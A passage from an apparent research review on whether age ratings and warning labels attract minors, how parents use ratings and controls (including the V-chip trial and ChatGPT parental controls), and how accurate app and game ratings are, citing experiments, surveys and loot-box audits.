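The lack of unlabelled groups matters because many experiments compared a restrictive rating with a mild one. The University of Wisconsin's *Movie ratings rated PG for “Poor Guide”* describes experiments in which Cantor showed boys the same bland synopsis of an invented film. Boys who believed the film was rated R were more likely to want to see it than those who believed it was PG. The R may have attracted them, or the PG may have put them off by suggesting a film for small children, and only a group given no rating can separate the two effects.

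### Short descriptions and real covers

Experiments published after the meta-analysis gave conflicting results. In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) suspected that the results differed because the experiments used different materials. They reviewed earlier experiments, in many of which participants got very little information about the product and a label that was hard to miss. The table compares most of these earlier experiments with their own.

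| Experiment | Participants | What they learned about the product | Label | Did the label add appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 1980 | 65, aged 15–18 | 175-word synopses of invented films | Film rating on its own line | No |
| Simmons, 1992 | 65 college students | Titles of rock albums | Statement that one album was the only one declared legally obscene in Britain | Yes |
| Christenson, 1992 | 145, aged 11–15 | Real album covers | Sticker for explicit lyrics | No |
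| Bushman and Stack, 1996 | 360 college students | One-paragraph descriptions of invented films | Capital letters between asterisks | Yes |
| Cantor and Harrison, 1997 | 297, aged 5–14 | One-sentence descriptions of programmes | Film ratings such as PG-13 | For boys only |
| Cantor and colleagues, 1998 | 374, aged 5–15 | One-sentence descriptions of programmes | Several rating systems | For film ratings only |
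| Bushman, 2006 | 900, aged 9–77 | One-paragraph descriptions of invented films | Bold capitals between asterisks | Yes |
| Nije Bijvank and colleagues, 2009 | 310, aged 7–17 | One-paragraph descriptions of games | Dutch and European symbols | Yes |
| Gosselt and colleagues, 2012 | 657, aged 9–11 and 13–15 | Real film and game covers | Dutch and European symbols at normal size | No |

The clearest contrast is between the two Dutch experiments, because both used the symbols that Dutch children see in shops. Marije Nije Bijvank, Konijn, Bushman and a fourth colleague asked children to read about six violent and six non-violent games and say how much they wanted to play each. Fox News' *Study* reports that the children were keener to play games with more restrictive age labels. HealthDay adds that violence labels also made games more appealing, particularly to boys.

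This attraction was broader than the meta-analysis would suggest, since it included girls and children aged 7 and 8. It was stronger in children with a strong tendency to do the opposite of what they are told, which supports reactance. The researchers warned that prohibition would make games "unspeakably desirable". That is a strong conclusion to draw when the children were given only a paragraph about each game and had little besides the labels to compare them by.

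Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 pupils ten DVD or game covers each on a laptop, at actual size and for ten seconds per cover. Six covers carried the symbols being tested and the other four had none. The computer randomly assigned each pupil to see no age symbol, "all ages", "12" or "16", with or without a set of symbols for violence, sex and abusive language. Pupils then rated the products' appeal on four ten-point scales.

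Age symbols made no difference. The average score was 6.00 without an age symbol, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough for the product and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. The study had about an 85% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.13, so it would almost certainly have detected the 0.21 from the meta-analysis. Among the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and appetite for excitement, the average was 6.16 without an age symbol and 6.15 when the pupil was too young.

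The content symbols made products slightly less appealing to pupils aged 9 to 11, who rated products with the symbols 6.12 and those without them 6.45 (*d* ≈ −0.26). The symbols had no detectable effect on pupils aged 13 to 15. The younger pupils' result is a tainted-fruit effect, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would suggest at their age, and it shows that at least some of them noticed the symbols.

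Results from the 13- to 15-year-olds show why an unlabelled group matters. Their average was 5.60 for products marked "16", 5.31 for products marked "all ages" and 5.66 for products with no age symbol. Products marked "16" scored no higher than those with no symbol, so the results don't suggest that the "16" attracted teenagers, although comparing only the two marked groups might have given that impression. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Any real difference could be explained more simply by teenagers not wanting to watch something meant for everyone.

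Peter Christenson found something similar in experiments with music. He showed 11- to 15-year-olds the covers of a hard rock album and a pop album, some with the American "Parental Advisory" sticker for explicit lyrics. In one version, the experimenter drew attention to the sticker. If anything, the stickers made the albums less appealing. So a more prominent label doesn't always make a product more attractive, and seeing the product itself may matter more.

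The realistic experiments deserve more weight for products that children find in a shop or an app store, where a label sits beside pictures and a description. They do not rule out a forbidden-fruit effect in some circumstances. Gosselt and colleagues chose films and games that were unfamiliar to most pupils and only moderately appealing to them. The pupils also judged the covers individually, so the researchers could not observe whether an "18" gives a game prestige among friends. The older experiments may be a better guide for bare television listings, where less information competes with the rating.

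### Telling the explanations apart

Bushman's 2006 experiment is the best evidence that warning labels can attract people through more than the information they give. It compared warning labels, information labels and no label on descriptions of violent programmes. An information label describes a programme's content, while a warning label also advises caution. According to Decock and Van Looy's summary, warnings made the programmes more appealing than information labels or no label did.

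If people used labels only to find violence, an information label should have attracted them just as much as a warning. Reactance is a plausible reason for the difference, because advice to be careful is closer to an instruction than a description of the content is. However, Bushman printed the labels in bold capitals between asterisks and put them only on violent programmes. The experiment therefore shows how a conspicuous warning affects interest in a violent programme with a short description, but not how a small icon affects interest in an app.

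Decock and Van Looy compared minors with adults, which separates the explanations more directly. They recruited 20 people under 18 (average age 14.5) and 21 adults (average age 22), and designed six covers for invented PlayStation games. Two covers looked friendly, including one of a panda with a soap bubble, and four looked dark and threatening. Each cover appeared with no label, an "18", a violence symbol, or a skull and crossbones that the researchers had made up.

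Participants saw two covers at a time and had five seconds to choose the game they would rather buy or play. They did this 240 times, so each version of each cover came up 20 times. Minors chose labelled covers about 1.4 more times than unlabelled ones, but labels made no difference to the adults' choices.

The adults' indifference supports reactance, since an "18" does not restrict them. But the violence symbol attracted minors about as much as the "18" did, which reactance does not easily explain because the symbol sets no age limit. Decock and Van Looy concluded that the process is more complicated than a reaction to being forbidden something. Perhaps minors read both labels as signs that a game is not meant for them, and the violence symbol also tells them something about the game's content.

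The pictures on the covers mattered much more than the labels. Minors chose a dark cover almost nine more times out of 20 than a friendly one. Labels had a detectable effect only on friendly covers. The information explanation predicts this, because an "18" changes a buyer's expectations more when the cover shows a panda than when it shows an alien in a ruined city.

The invented skull symbol had no clear effect. Participants were less familiar with it than with the real labels, and most of those who guessed at its meaning thought it stood for death in the game. Young people may need to know what a symbol means before it can attract or repel them, which would be a problem for a new risk rating.

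This experiment had only 41 participants, so its results cannot outweigh those of Gosselt and colleagues, who had 16 times as many. It also showed the same six pictures repeatedly with different labels, which may have made participants pay unusual attention to the labels. Its main value is the comparison between minors and adults, which is worth repeating with many more participants.

Poor measurement has also made the dispute hard to settle. Decock and Van Looy had to discard their reactance questionnaire because answers were not consistent enough across its items. Gosselt and colleagues' reactance scale was somewhat better but still weak. Researchers who cannot reliably identify the most rebellious children may miss a real effect among them.

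### From appeal to behaviour

Most of these researchers asked people what they wanted, which may differ from what they do. Evidence on behaviour comes from research on trigger warnings, notices that a post or a text contains something distressing. Victoria Bridgland, a psychologist at Flinders University in Australia, and two colleagues asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a daily diary for a week, recording the warnings they saw on social media and whether they looked at the content. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reported that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content.

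The "nearly 90%" probably includes people who looked on some occasions and not on others, so it does not mean that participants opened 90% of the posts. Dolan (2025), in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, reports that nearly half of the participants saw at least one warning during the week, and those who did saw about four on average. About 11% of those who saw a warning avoided the content every time, and more than a third looked every time.

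More than half said they looked out of curiosity. Bridgland thinks that a vague warning, sometimes only the letters "TW", makes people want to know what it leaves out. Such a warning attracts people by revealing too little, unlike a label that helps them find violence. A precise description might satisfy their curiosity, but it would also help anyone looking for that kind of material.

Bridgland also refers to a forbidden-fruit effect, but the diary study cannot show one because it had no comparison group that saw the same posts without warnings. Those who looked might have looked anyway, since people scrolling through a feed usually see whatever comes next. The study did find that warnings rarely led to consistent avoidance, and that people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely than others to avoid the content.

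The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises a meta-analysis by Bridgland and colleagues of controlled experiments on content warnings. Across the five studies that measured avoidance, people viewed troubling material at about the same rate with or without a warning. One chapter of Bridgland's doctoral thesis, *Is forewarned forearmed?*, describes people who seemed eager to view material that carried a trigger warning rather than a neutral message. The meta-analysis is a better guide to the typical effect because it pools several studies, and it suggests that warnings don't keep many people away or draw many extra people in.

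These findings apply to teenagers only by inference, since the diary participants were 17 or older. A trigger warning also differs from an age rating because it leaves the decision to the viewer and doesn't tell anyone they are too young.

### The effect of wording

Much of the newer research on reactance concerns persuasive messages, such as health campaigns, rather than ratings. These studies compare forceful language ("you must stop") with softer wording. Li and Shi's *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined results from about two decades of such work and reported correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

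Language that threatened people's freedom increased reactance, with an *r* of 0.20 across 53 results. That is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.4, roughly twice the average effect of restrictive labels on the appeal of media at ages 8 to 17. Such language also made people angrier (*r* = 0.21), and angrier people were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23). It made no real difference whether a message described what people would gain by following the advice or lose by ignoring it.

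A forceful message may reduce persuasion much less than it increases anger. If anger makes people resist, multiplying the two correlations (0.21 × −0.23) estimates the persuasion lost through anger at about −0.05, or a *d* of around −0.1. This estimate is rough because irritated people may also resist for other reasons, and people who already disagree with a message may be the ones who get angry.

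*Ditch the directives*, from Li and Shi's university, Hong Kong Baptist University, goes further and reports that forceful language drives audiences to do the opposite of what the message requests. The correlations do not establish that, because they would look the same if forceful messages merely persuaded fewer people and nobody did the opposite. They therefore can't show whether teenagers would ignore a forceful warning on a chatbot or use the chatbot more because of it.

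*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants in all, partly because earlier studies disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion. The evidence linking a threatening tone to irritation is therefore stronger than the evidence linking irritation to behaviour.

An age rating such as "18+" implies a forceful instruction, while a longer warning can be gentle or harsh. By this evidence, "Under-18s must not use this app" is more likely to annoy a 16-year-old than "We tested this app and it gave dangerous advice about dieting". The second warning also gives teenagers a reason they can assess for themselves.

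### What to expect from a label on a familiar chatbot

A label probably affects teenagers less when they already use the product. Gosselt and colleagues avoided films and games that their pupils knew, because pupils would have judged those by their own experience or by what friends had told them. Similarly, an "18+" on ChatGPT's store page would add very little to what a teenager already knows from a year of using it for homework help.

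The older evidence therefore gives a rough upper limit for the average effect. If the meta-analysis applied in full, and teenagers who saw the label were paired at random with teenagers who did not, the one who saw it would want the chatbot more in about 56 out of 100 pairs. Familiarity should bring that closer to 50, which would mean no effect. The change in use could be smaller still, because many teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork rather than for fun.

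Children could respond more strongly to ratings on companion apps than the average suggests. Apple's new minimum rating of 18+ for companions with sexual or romantic content also indicates what the apps contain, so a 14-year-old who wants a flirtatious chatbot can use the rating to find one, even if they feel no urge to rebel. But the name of an app like "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend" already gives most of that information, so the rating may add little, just as labels added little to dark game covers.

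The Youth AI Safety Institute's "unacceptable risk" rating for ChatGPT is less likely to make teenagers want to use it more. The rating comes from an outside tester, doesn't stop teenagers from using ChatGPT, and doesn't suggest that they will find exciting content there. It could make them curious if they saw only the words "unacceptable risk", as "TW" (trigger warning) seems to do on social media. Briefly describing the failures behind the rating would leave them less to wonder about, though some might then try to reproduce those failures.

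Heavy users may react differently than other users. Schumpe and Leander describe a pilot study in which researchers pointed out the harmful consequences of people's behaviour. People weakly committed to their goal became less willing to continue, while strongly committed people became more willing. If the same happened with chatbots, a warning could discourage a casual user but make a lonely teenager more determined to keep using a companion chatbot. One pilot study of a different behaviour is weak evidence for this, but it is a good reason to report results for heavy users separately.

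A rating that takes away something teenagers already have is also more threatening than a rating on a game they don't know. Schumpe and Leander cite evidence that reactance is stronger just before a restriction begins than after it has taken effect. They also discuss a theory that motivation is weakest when a barrier is either trivial or impossible to overcome. An "18+" label that a teenager can dismiss with one tap should then provoke little reactance, and so should a reliable block once it is in place. A block announced weeks in advance, or an age check that users can get past with some effort, would be more likely to provoke it.

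Younger children could respond the opposite way. In Gosselt and colleagues' experiment, content symbols made products less appealing at ages 9 to 11, when many children are just starting to use chatbots. A clear content label might discourage a 10-year-old from trying a companion app if the child sees and understands it. A parent who controls the download could make that effect much larger or irrelevant.

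Schumpe and Leander's main practical advice is to offer people another way to get what they want instead of only telling them to stop. A 15-year-old who talks to an AI companion out of loneliness would still be lonely after reading an "18+" label. On this theory, a label that also pointed to a moderated peer group or a counsellor would provoke less resistance, but only if the teenager saw the alternative as a real substitute for the chatbot.

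## Do parents use ratings, and does it change what children do?

Many parents say they use ratings, but few set up the tools that enforce them. The evidence that either changes what children watch or play is weak. Ratings for AI chatbots face an extra obstacle because many parents don't know their teenager uses one.

### Four steps

Suppose a 10-year-old asks for a video game rated M. For the rating to matter, his father has to know that games carry ratings, understand that M means 17 and up, check the rating before he buys, and refuse the game or limit how the boy plays it. Survey researchers often ask parents only whether they "use" ratings, which could mean checking them now and then or enforcing them strictly.

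Two American surveys from the early years of television ratings help to separate the steps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a survey of 1,235 parents in 2000, and the Kaiser Family Foundation, a nonprofit, ran the other survey in 2001. Neither organisation makes or rates entertainment. The table shows findings from US surveys in those two years.

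| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowing that a rating exists | 50% of parents knew about television ratings, down from 70% three years earlier |
| Understanding it | 5% knew that the letter D on a television programme means suggestive dialogue |
| Consulting it | About 80% said they used film ratings; between 39% and 59% said they used those for television and games |
| Enforcing it | 7% had used a V-chip, a device that blocks television programmes by their rating |

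In one survey, only half of parents knew about the television ratings, yet the Los Angeles Times (2001) reports that 56% told Kaiser they used them. The wording of the questions may explain some of the discrepancy. Parents may also say they use ratings because careful parents are supposed to, so the figures for use are probably too high.

Film ratings may work better than television ratings because parents usually decide about a film once, before anyone buys a ticket. Television involves a new decision every half hour, often when no parent is in the room. Parents can likewise decide once about a chatbot when a child asks to download it, but using it afterward involves repeated decisions, often without a parent present.

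Kaiser's figures suggest that most parents who owned a V-chip but didn't use it were unaware they had one. According to CBS News' *V-Chip Still Not Taking Flight*, 40% of families owned a set with the device. The Los Angeles Times adds that 53% of those owners didn't know they had it, and that nearly two thirds of those who did know didn't use it. About 17% of owners, or 7% of all parents, therefore used the V-chip.

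### The labels parents prefer

Parents would rather know what a product contains than how old a child should be to use it. In the seven polls that Bushman and Cantor combined in their 2003 review, 64.7% of parents preferred content labels and 25.4% preferred age ratings.

This preference is awkward because only 5% of parents know that the letter D stands for "suggestive dialogue". The problem is probably the abbreviation more than the idea, since the full phrase is easy to understand. Apple writes its content labels in words, which avoids this problem, but parents still have to scroll down the store page to find them.

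Blocking tools can also limit how parents act on ratings. A V-chip could block by content as well as by age, but Apple's Screen Time blocks apps above a chosen age rating. A mother who doesn't mind violence but objects to sexual content can learn about both from the labels, yet she can only set an age limit.

Parents' views of chatbots depend heavily on what their child uses them for. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that about eight in ten American parents of teenagers would accept their teenager using a chatbot to search for information. Fewer than a third would accept casual conversation, and 18% would accept emotional support or advice. ChatGPT does all of these things under a single 13+ rating, so most parents can't use the rating to distinguish the uses they would accept from those they wouldn't.

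### The V-chip trial

The best evidence on what parents do, rather than what they say they do, comes from a trial of the V-chip in Philadelphia. The chip reads a rating that broadcasters include in the television signal and blocks any programme rated above the limit a parent has set. A 1996 law made V-chips compulsory in new American sets of 13 inches or larger from January 2000.

Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, followed 150 families for a year, each with a child aged 7 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned the families to three groups. In the first, 58 families received a new television with a V-chip, and the mothers learned how to program it and what the ratings meant. In the second, 52 families received the same television and a general tour of its features, including the parental controls menu. In the third, 40 families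 received money and no television. The researchers disguised the study's purpose, and only 11% of parents guessed it. A private foundation funded the study.

| After one year | Families with V-chip training | Families with a general tour | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip switched on | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Tried it, but had it off | 26% | 17% | 22% |
| Never used it | 64% | 77% | 70% |

Nine of 110 families had the V-chip on when the researchers came back. The sample is small, so the true rate for such families could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Even 15% would be low for a free device that the researchers had pointed out in the family's living room. In the group that received no television, five families bought a set with a V-chip during the year. Only two knew the set had one, and none used it.

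Jordan and Woodard report that training made families significantly more likely to try the V-chip (36% against 23%), but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. With groups of 58 and 52 families, a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time by a standard test, even if training had no effect.

Many of the obstacles were practical. More than a third of the families (35%) said their television couldn't block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them that it could. To program the device, parents had to go through at least five menus, which disappeared if they were too slow, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families skipped the password and didn't realise that their settings had no effect without it. Of the 24 families who tried the device but had it off at the end of the study, ten had never got it to work.

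Other parents didn't want the V-chip. Among the families who never tried it, 32% said they didn't need it to supervise their children, and 23% said they trusted their children to choose well. Some of these parents expected to find it useful when their children were old enough to stay home alone. A better menu would not have changed these parents' minds, at least while their children were 7 to 10.

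The trial also helps to explain why a survey found much higher use. Deseret News' *V-chips and filters not widely used* reports that two in five parents in Annenberg's 2000 survey said they had a V-chip or another blocking device, and that half of those had activated it, far more than the 8% in the trial. But parents who reported having a device knew about it, whereas many of the trial families did not know about theirs. If we leave out the 35% of trial families who thought their set couldn't block anything, and assume that none of them tried, about 46% of the remaining families used the V-chip at some point in the year, which is close to the survey's figure. Only about 13% of these remaining families still had it on at the end.

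So parents who truthfully say they have activated a control may no longer be using it. A company's count of parents who have "set up" its controls could overstate use in the same way. The number of families still using them a year later would be more informative.

### What happened when the V-chip was on

To remove the practical obstacles, Jordan and Woodard then visited 28 of the families, programmed each V-chip the way the parents wanted, and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction with the device was 8 out of 10, and 23 of the 25 who answered said they were very or somewhat likely to keep using it.

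The children's viewing barely changed. Most parents blocked only programmes rated TV-14 or TV-MA, and their children's favourites usually had milder ratings. Mothers valued the device mainly because it kept children from coming across something unsuitable while flicking through the channels. These findings come from the mothers' own accounts, with no comparison group, so the researchers could have missed a modest change in viewing.

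A rating limit changes a child's routine only if the child already uses something rated above the limit. Parents who set an iPhone to block apps rated above 13+ would still leave ChatGPT available, because it is rated 13+. The limit would block Apple's new 18+ category of romantic companions, which may be what the parents wanted to block. But a child who confides in ChatGPT every night could continue to do so.

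Children could also get around the V-chip. The average family in the follow-up had four televisions, so a child could watch a blocked programme on a set without the device. Several mothers complained that the V-chip let through advertisements, trailers and news, which were among their concerns. App controls have similar gaps, since a teenager can open a chatbot in a browser or on a school computer.

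### Do children play less when parents use ratings?

Russell Laczniak, a marketing professor at Iowa State University, and three colleagues surveyed 220 families with children aged 8 to 12. Parents reported how they used ESRB game ratings, how many hours their child played each week, and how the child misbehaved at school. The children separately reported how much they played and what rules they had. According to the university's *Video game ratings work, if you use them*, children spent less time on violent games when their parents used the ratings to choose games and set rules.

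The headline is stronger than the study's evidence supports. The survey measured everything at about the same time, and the researchers didn't assign any parents to use ratings. Parents who check ratings probably differ in other ways from parents who don't. They may be at home more, keep the console in the living room, or offer more alternatives to gaming. The researchers adjusted for gender, income, ethnicity, age and whether the home had one parent or two, but those factors don't measure how attentive a parent is.

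Children may also influence whether their parents use ratings. Parents can easily follow the ratings if their son dislikes violent games, but they may stop checking if he begs for a new shooter every week. This could make the survey overstate how much the ratings help. The survey could instead understate it if some parents start reading ratings because their son already plays violent games for hours.

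Another problem is that the same parents reported both their use of ratings and their child's hours of play. A parent who wants to appear careful might exaggerate their use of ratings and understate the hours. The children's separate answers are only a partial check on this, because children may not know how many hours they play.

Laczniak says that ratings help only if parents act on them, which takes time and effort. His team's earlier research found that parents who were both warm and restrictive were better at limiting violent play. Children of highly emotional and anxious parents tended to play more, regardless of how well those parents knew the ratings. These findings support the idea that much of the apparent effect of ratings comes from the kind of parent who uses them.

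The survey is therefore consistent with ratings helping parents who already intend to set limits, but it doesn't show that persuading other parents to read ratings would reduce violent play. A trial could test this by teaching a random half of parents to use ratings and comparing console records from both groups. The V-chip trial came close to this design for television, but too few families used the device to show much about its effect on children.

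Surveys of parental controls have the same weakness. MadeForMums' *Parental controls and communication best for children’s online safety* describes a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit that works with technology companies. Parents whose children had less screen time were more likely to use controls. The controls may have reduced screen time, or strict parents may both use controls and limit screen time in other ways.

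### When rules provoke defiance

Parents who act on a rating take a choice away from their teenager, which could provoke reactance, the urge to resist a loss of freedom. Some psychologists fear that ratings themselves have this effect. The risk seems to depend more on how parents treat their teenagers than on whether they set rules.

Van Petegem, Soenens and colleagues (2015), in *Rebels With a Cause*, compared two predictions. Reactance theory suggests that any rule restricting a teenager's freedom can cause defiance. Self-determination theory holds that people need to feel some ownership of their actions. It predicts little defiance when a parent sets a clear limit, explains it and leaves room for choice within it, but more when a parent enforces the same limit with guilt, threats or a withdrawal of affection.

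In the first of four studies, 544 Belgian students aged 14 to 21 described their parents and themselves. Controlling parenting, which relies on pressure, correlated at about 0.4 with how readily the students resisted their parents. The correlation for rule-setting was practically zero. The students who felt most pressured also tended to report more misbehaviour.

Students who resist everything may describe ordinary parents as controlling, and a teenager's defiance can drive a patient parent to threats. The researchers therefore also used parents' reports in one study and hypothetical scenarios in another, and both gave some support to their account. They also cite an earlier study in which communicating prohibitions in a controlling way predicted more defiance a year later, which makes it less likely that the defiance came first.

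None of this research was about media. Students answered questions about rule-setting, such as whether their parents had clear expectations for behaviour in and outside the home, and could say yes without ever having lost access to an app. A ban on something a teenager uses every day might cause more resistance than a general expectation.

How much a teenager values the product should matter too. When the Youth AI Safety Institute asked young people to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of those aged 9 to 12 and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. In most homes, a rule about ChatGPT would probably cause fewer arguments than one about YouTube. But for the minority of young people who depend on a chatbot for comfort, it could be the hardest rule to accept.

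These results support ratings that give parents a reason they can pass on to their children. A 15-year-old who hears only "It's rated 18" has little to discuss. If a parent can say "Testers posed as teenagers with eating disorders, and it didn't alert their parents", the two of them can look up the claim and argue about it, and the parent's rule seems less arbitrary.

### What children think suits their age

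Children object to age ratings because children of the same age differ, which is much the same reason Valenti gave the Senate. Researchers from three universities in Canada and Britain have held yearly focus groups with the same 34 children, who were aged 6 to 12 when they joined. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *What Children Think About "Age Appropriateness" in Games* gives early findings from these groups.

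The children accepted that age matters, but thought maturity, realism and personal taste mattered as much or more. Some said violence made a game unsuitable for them, while others said they and their friends could handle gore. Many had trouble finding games that suited them.

The children repeatedly asked for clearer and more detailed content warnings. One 9-year-old described a game about a cute fox that turned frightening partway through, and called it "kind of deceptive". The child stopped playing, and a warning at the start might have helped them avoid the game altogether. Children who want to avoid something can use a content label without a parent enforcing it, and researchers who look only for children who defy ratings could miss them.

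The parents' answers about controls often contradicted their children's. Some children didn't know what parental controls did, and some suggested that game companies should invent them. One 9-year-old said, "I have parental controls, but my parents don't know there is parent controls." The study included only 34 children, so it can't show how common such confusion is, but it suggests that surveying only parents would give an unreliable count of how many children have parental controls.

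Fifteen-year-olds may not want the same labels for chatbots, because a warning can describe a game's storyline in advance, while a chatbot's replies depend on the conversation. But like the fox game, a chatbot can seem harmless for an hour and then change, and users can't tell from an age rating when that will happen.

### What parents know about chatbots

A parent has to know that a child uses a chatbot before any rating can help. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did, so at least one in five teenage users had a parent who didn't report it. Most of these parents were probably unsure rather than wrong, since about three in ten of all parents said they didn't know whether their teenager used chatbots.

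FOSI (2026) found that parents underestimated their children's digital lives, especially when it came to AI. It surveyed 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States, and slightly more of each in Australia.

A parent who knows only that a child uses "AI" still cannot look up a rating, because each rating applies to a particular product. McClain and colleagues asked parents whether their teenager used chatbots but not which ones. The nearest British evidence is about other services. DSIT's *Media Literacy Parents Study Management Summary* reports a government-funded YouGov survey in which four in five parents of children aged 8 to 14 were confident that they knew which online platforms their children used. The question gave Instagram, YouTube and Roblox as examples. Nobody checked the parents' answers against the children's phones, and a parent who can name a child's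 favourite game may not have heard of the child's companion app.

Many families haven't discussed chatbots or AI safety. Roughly four in ten parents told McClain and colleagues that they had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, more than four in ten said no parent had ever talked with them about AI safety. Parents' and children's accounts often differ, but here they are similar, although the questions were not the same.

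Relying on parents will also protect some children less than others. In households earning under $30,000 a year, 43% of parents had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% in the highest income group. Lower-income parents were also more willing to accept a chatbot as a source of emotional support (three in ten were). If a published warning about emotional reliance reached these parents, it might give them more new information than it would give others.

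### Parental controls on chatbots

To turn on ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent sends an invitation that the teenager has to accept, or the teenager invites the parent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Once the accounts are linked, a parent can block access at certain hours, schedule study sessions, and switch off features such as voice mode and group chats, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that teenagers can't change the settings a parent manages but can disconnect the account, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent.

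Parents could use the V-chip's password to block programs without the child's agreement, whereas ChatGPT's parental controls require the teenager's consent. If Van Petegem and colleagues are right about pressure, teenagers should be less defiant about controls they have agreed to. But the teenagers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, and a parent who wants to insist has to do it in person.

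Other companies have chosen controls that inform parents more than they restrict children. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that parents can now see which topics their children have raised with Meta's chatbot, but not the conversations. Parents can learn about their own child's use from these controls, which they can't do from a rating. This may help a mother who doesn't know whether her son uses AI for homework or companionship, if she knows he uses Meta AI and has set up supervision.

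Few public figures show how many parents use these controls. OpenAI released its first report on teenage use in October 2026. The Reuters account in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives teenagers' average time on ChatGPT and the share who use it for more than three hours without stopping, but not the number of parents who have linked their accounts. Stephen Balkam, who runs FOSI, says "adoption remains low" for parental controls in general, even as more become available.

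The V-chip offers a very rough guide to how many parents might use chatbot controls. A little over a third of the parents who knew they had a V-chip used it. If the same share of parents who know that their teenager uses a chatbot were to link accounts, the controls would cover fewer than three in ten teenage users. The share could be higher, because linking two accounts is easier than working through the V-chip's five menus. It could also be much lower, because the teenager has to agree and some parents will never learn that the controls exist.

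Automatic protections avoid most of these steps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company puts users it believes are under 18 into the teen version, and parents don't have to do anything. The V-chip follow-up suggests that many parents would welcome this, since most of the mothers wanted to keep the device once someone else had programmed it. An automatic setting protects a child only if it works and recognises the child's age. Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree about whether the alerts to linked parents work as promised.

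### Would a risk rating change a parent's decision?

The evidence on this question is indirect. The Youth AI Safety Institute's "unacceptable" rating of ChatGPT for Teens comes with advice to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer something safer. This advice is clearer than a 13+ rating. But the older surveys suggest that most parents will not read it, because they would have to know that the institute exists, know that their child uses ChatGPT, and look for the rating.

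Parents who do find the rating may already agree with it. Most parents object to chatbots as a source of emotional support, and those who object most are probably the most likely to look for a safety rating. If they then block the app, it would be hard to tell whether the rating changed their decision or only confirmed it. The rating might have more influence on parents who think of ChatGPT as a homework tool and have never considered what else their child could ask it.

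Some parents may also decide that a total ban would mean giving up too much. About six in ten accept chatbots for help with schoolwork, but they can't tell from a rating of the whole product whether they could allow that use and block the rest. A parent who reads "unacceptable" and does nothing may therefore have understood the rating but not want to take away a teenager's help with schoolwork.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit parents whose teenagers use ChatGPT and randomly show them the App Store page, the institute's rating, or the rating with instructions for linking accounts. After a month and again after a year, they could check how many accounts were still linked and how much the teenagers used ChatGPT and other chatbots, since a teenager who loses access to one can download another in a minute. Comparing the two groups that saw the rating would show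 whether parents ignore ratings because they are unconvinced or because nobody has told them what to do next.

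## Do ratings describe the product correctly?

Many ratings of mobile games and AI apps are wrong. Auditors found that most of the popular Google Play games with loot boxes lacked the loot box label, and that Apple's store listed AI girlfriend apps as suitable for young children. Outside testers examine chatbots more closely than app stores do, but a chatbot can change before the testers publish their results.

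A rating can mislead if the seller rated its own product too leniently, if the standard behind the rating has changed, or if the product has changed since it was rated.

### Developers who rate their own games

Loot boxes, purchases with random contents, are a good test of self-rating because an auditor can play a game and see whether it sells them. In April 2020, ESRB and PEGI announced the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games that sell them. Google Play shows the same label, based on the developer's answers to the ratings questionnaire.

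In *Beneath the label* (2023), Leon Xiao, a specialist in loot-box regulation, looked up popular Google Play games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. If a game had no loot-box label, Xiao checked whether it still sold them. Of the games that still sold loot boxes, 71% had no label.

If most games with loot boxes lack a label, a parent who sees no label may wrongly conclude that a game has none. Suppose that 60 of 100 popular games sell loot boxes. If 71% of those lack the label, about 43 games have loot boxes and no label, and another 40 have neither. A parent who picks one of these 83 unlabelled games has a 52% chance of getting one with loot boxes, only slightly lower than the 60% chance for a game picked at random.

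Many of the developers had broken no rule. The coalition behind the questionnaire required the label only for games submitted after February 2022, so older popular games didn't need it. ESRB also refused to label games it had already rated, while PEGI went back and labelled many older games. Xiao found only five cases in which one of the two boards had clearly missed a loot box, and concluded that buyers could generally trust both boards' labels on new games. Labels seem to be more accurate when a board rates the game directly.

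Compulsory ratings can be wrong too. Since September 2024, Australian law has required games with loot boxes to be rated at least M, for ages 15 and up, and games with simulated gambling to be rated R 18+. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) describes an audit that Marcus Carter led a year later with Xiao's help. It found the wrong rating on 20% of the top 100 games in Apple's app store and 48% of the top 100 in Google's. The maximum penalty was around $6,000, while some of these games earn millions of dollars a day.

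Xiao's earlier work on a different rule suggests that laws can achieve higher compliance. Apple requires games to publish the odds of winning each item in a loot box. Among the highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain, where only Apple's rule applied, 64% of those with loot boxes published the odds. In mainland China, where the law requires it, 95.6% did. Enforcement may explain why compliance was so much higher under Chinese law than under Australian law, though the two laws also have different requirements.

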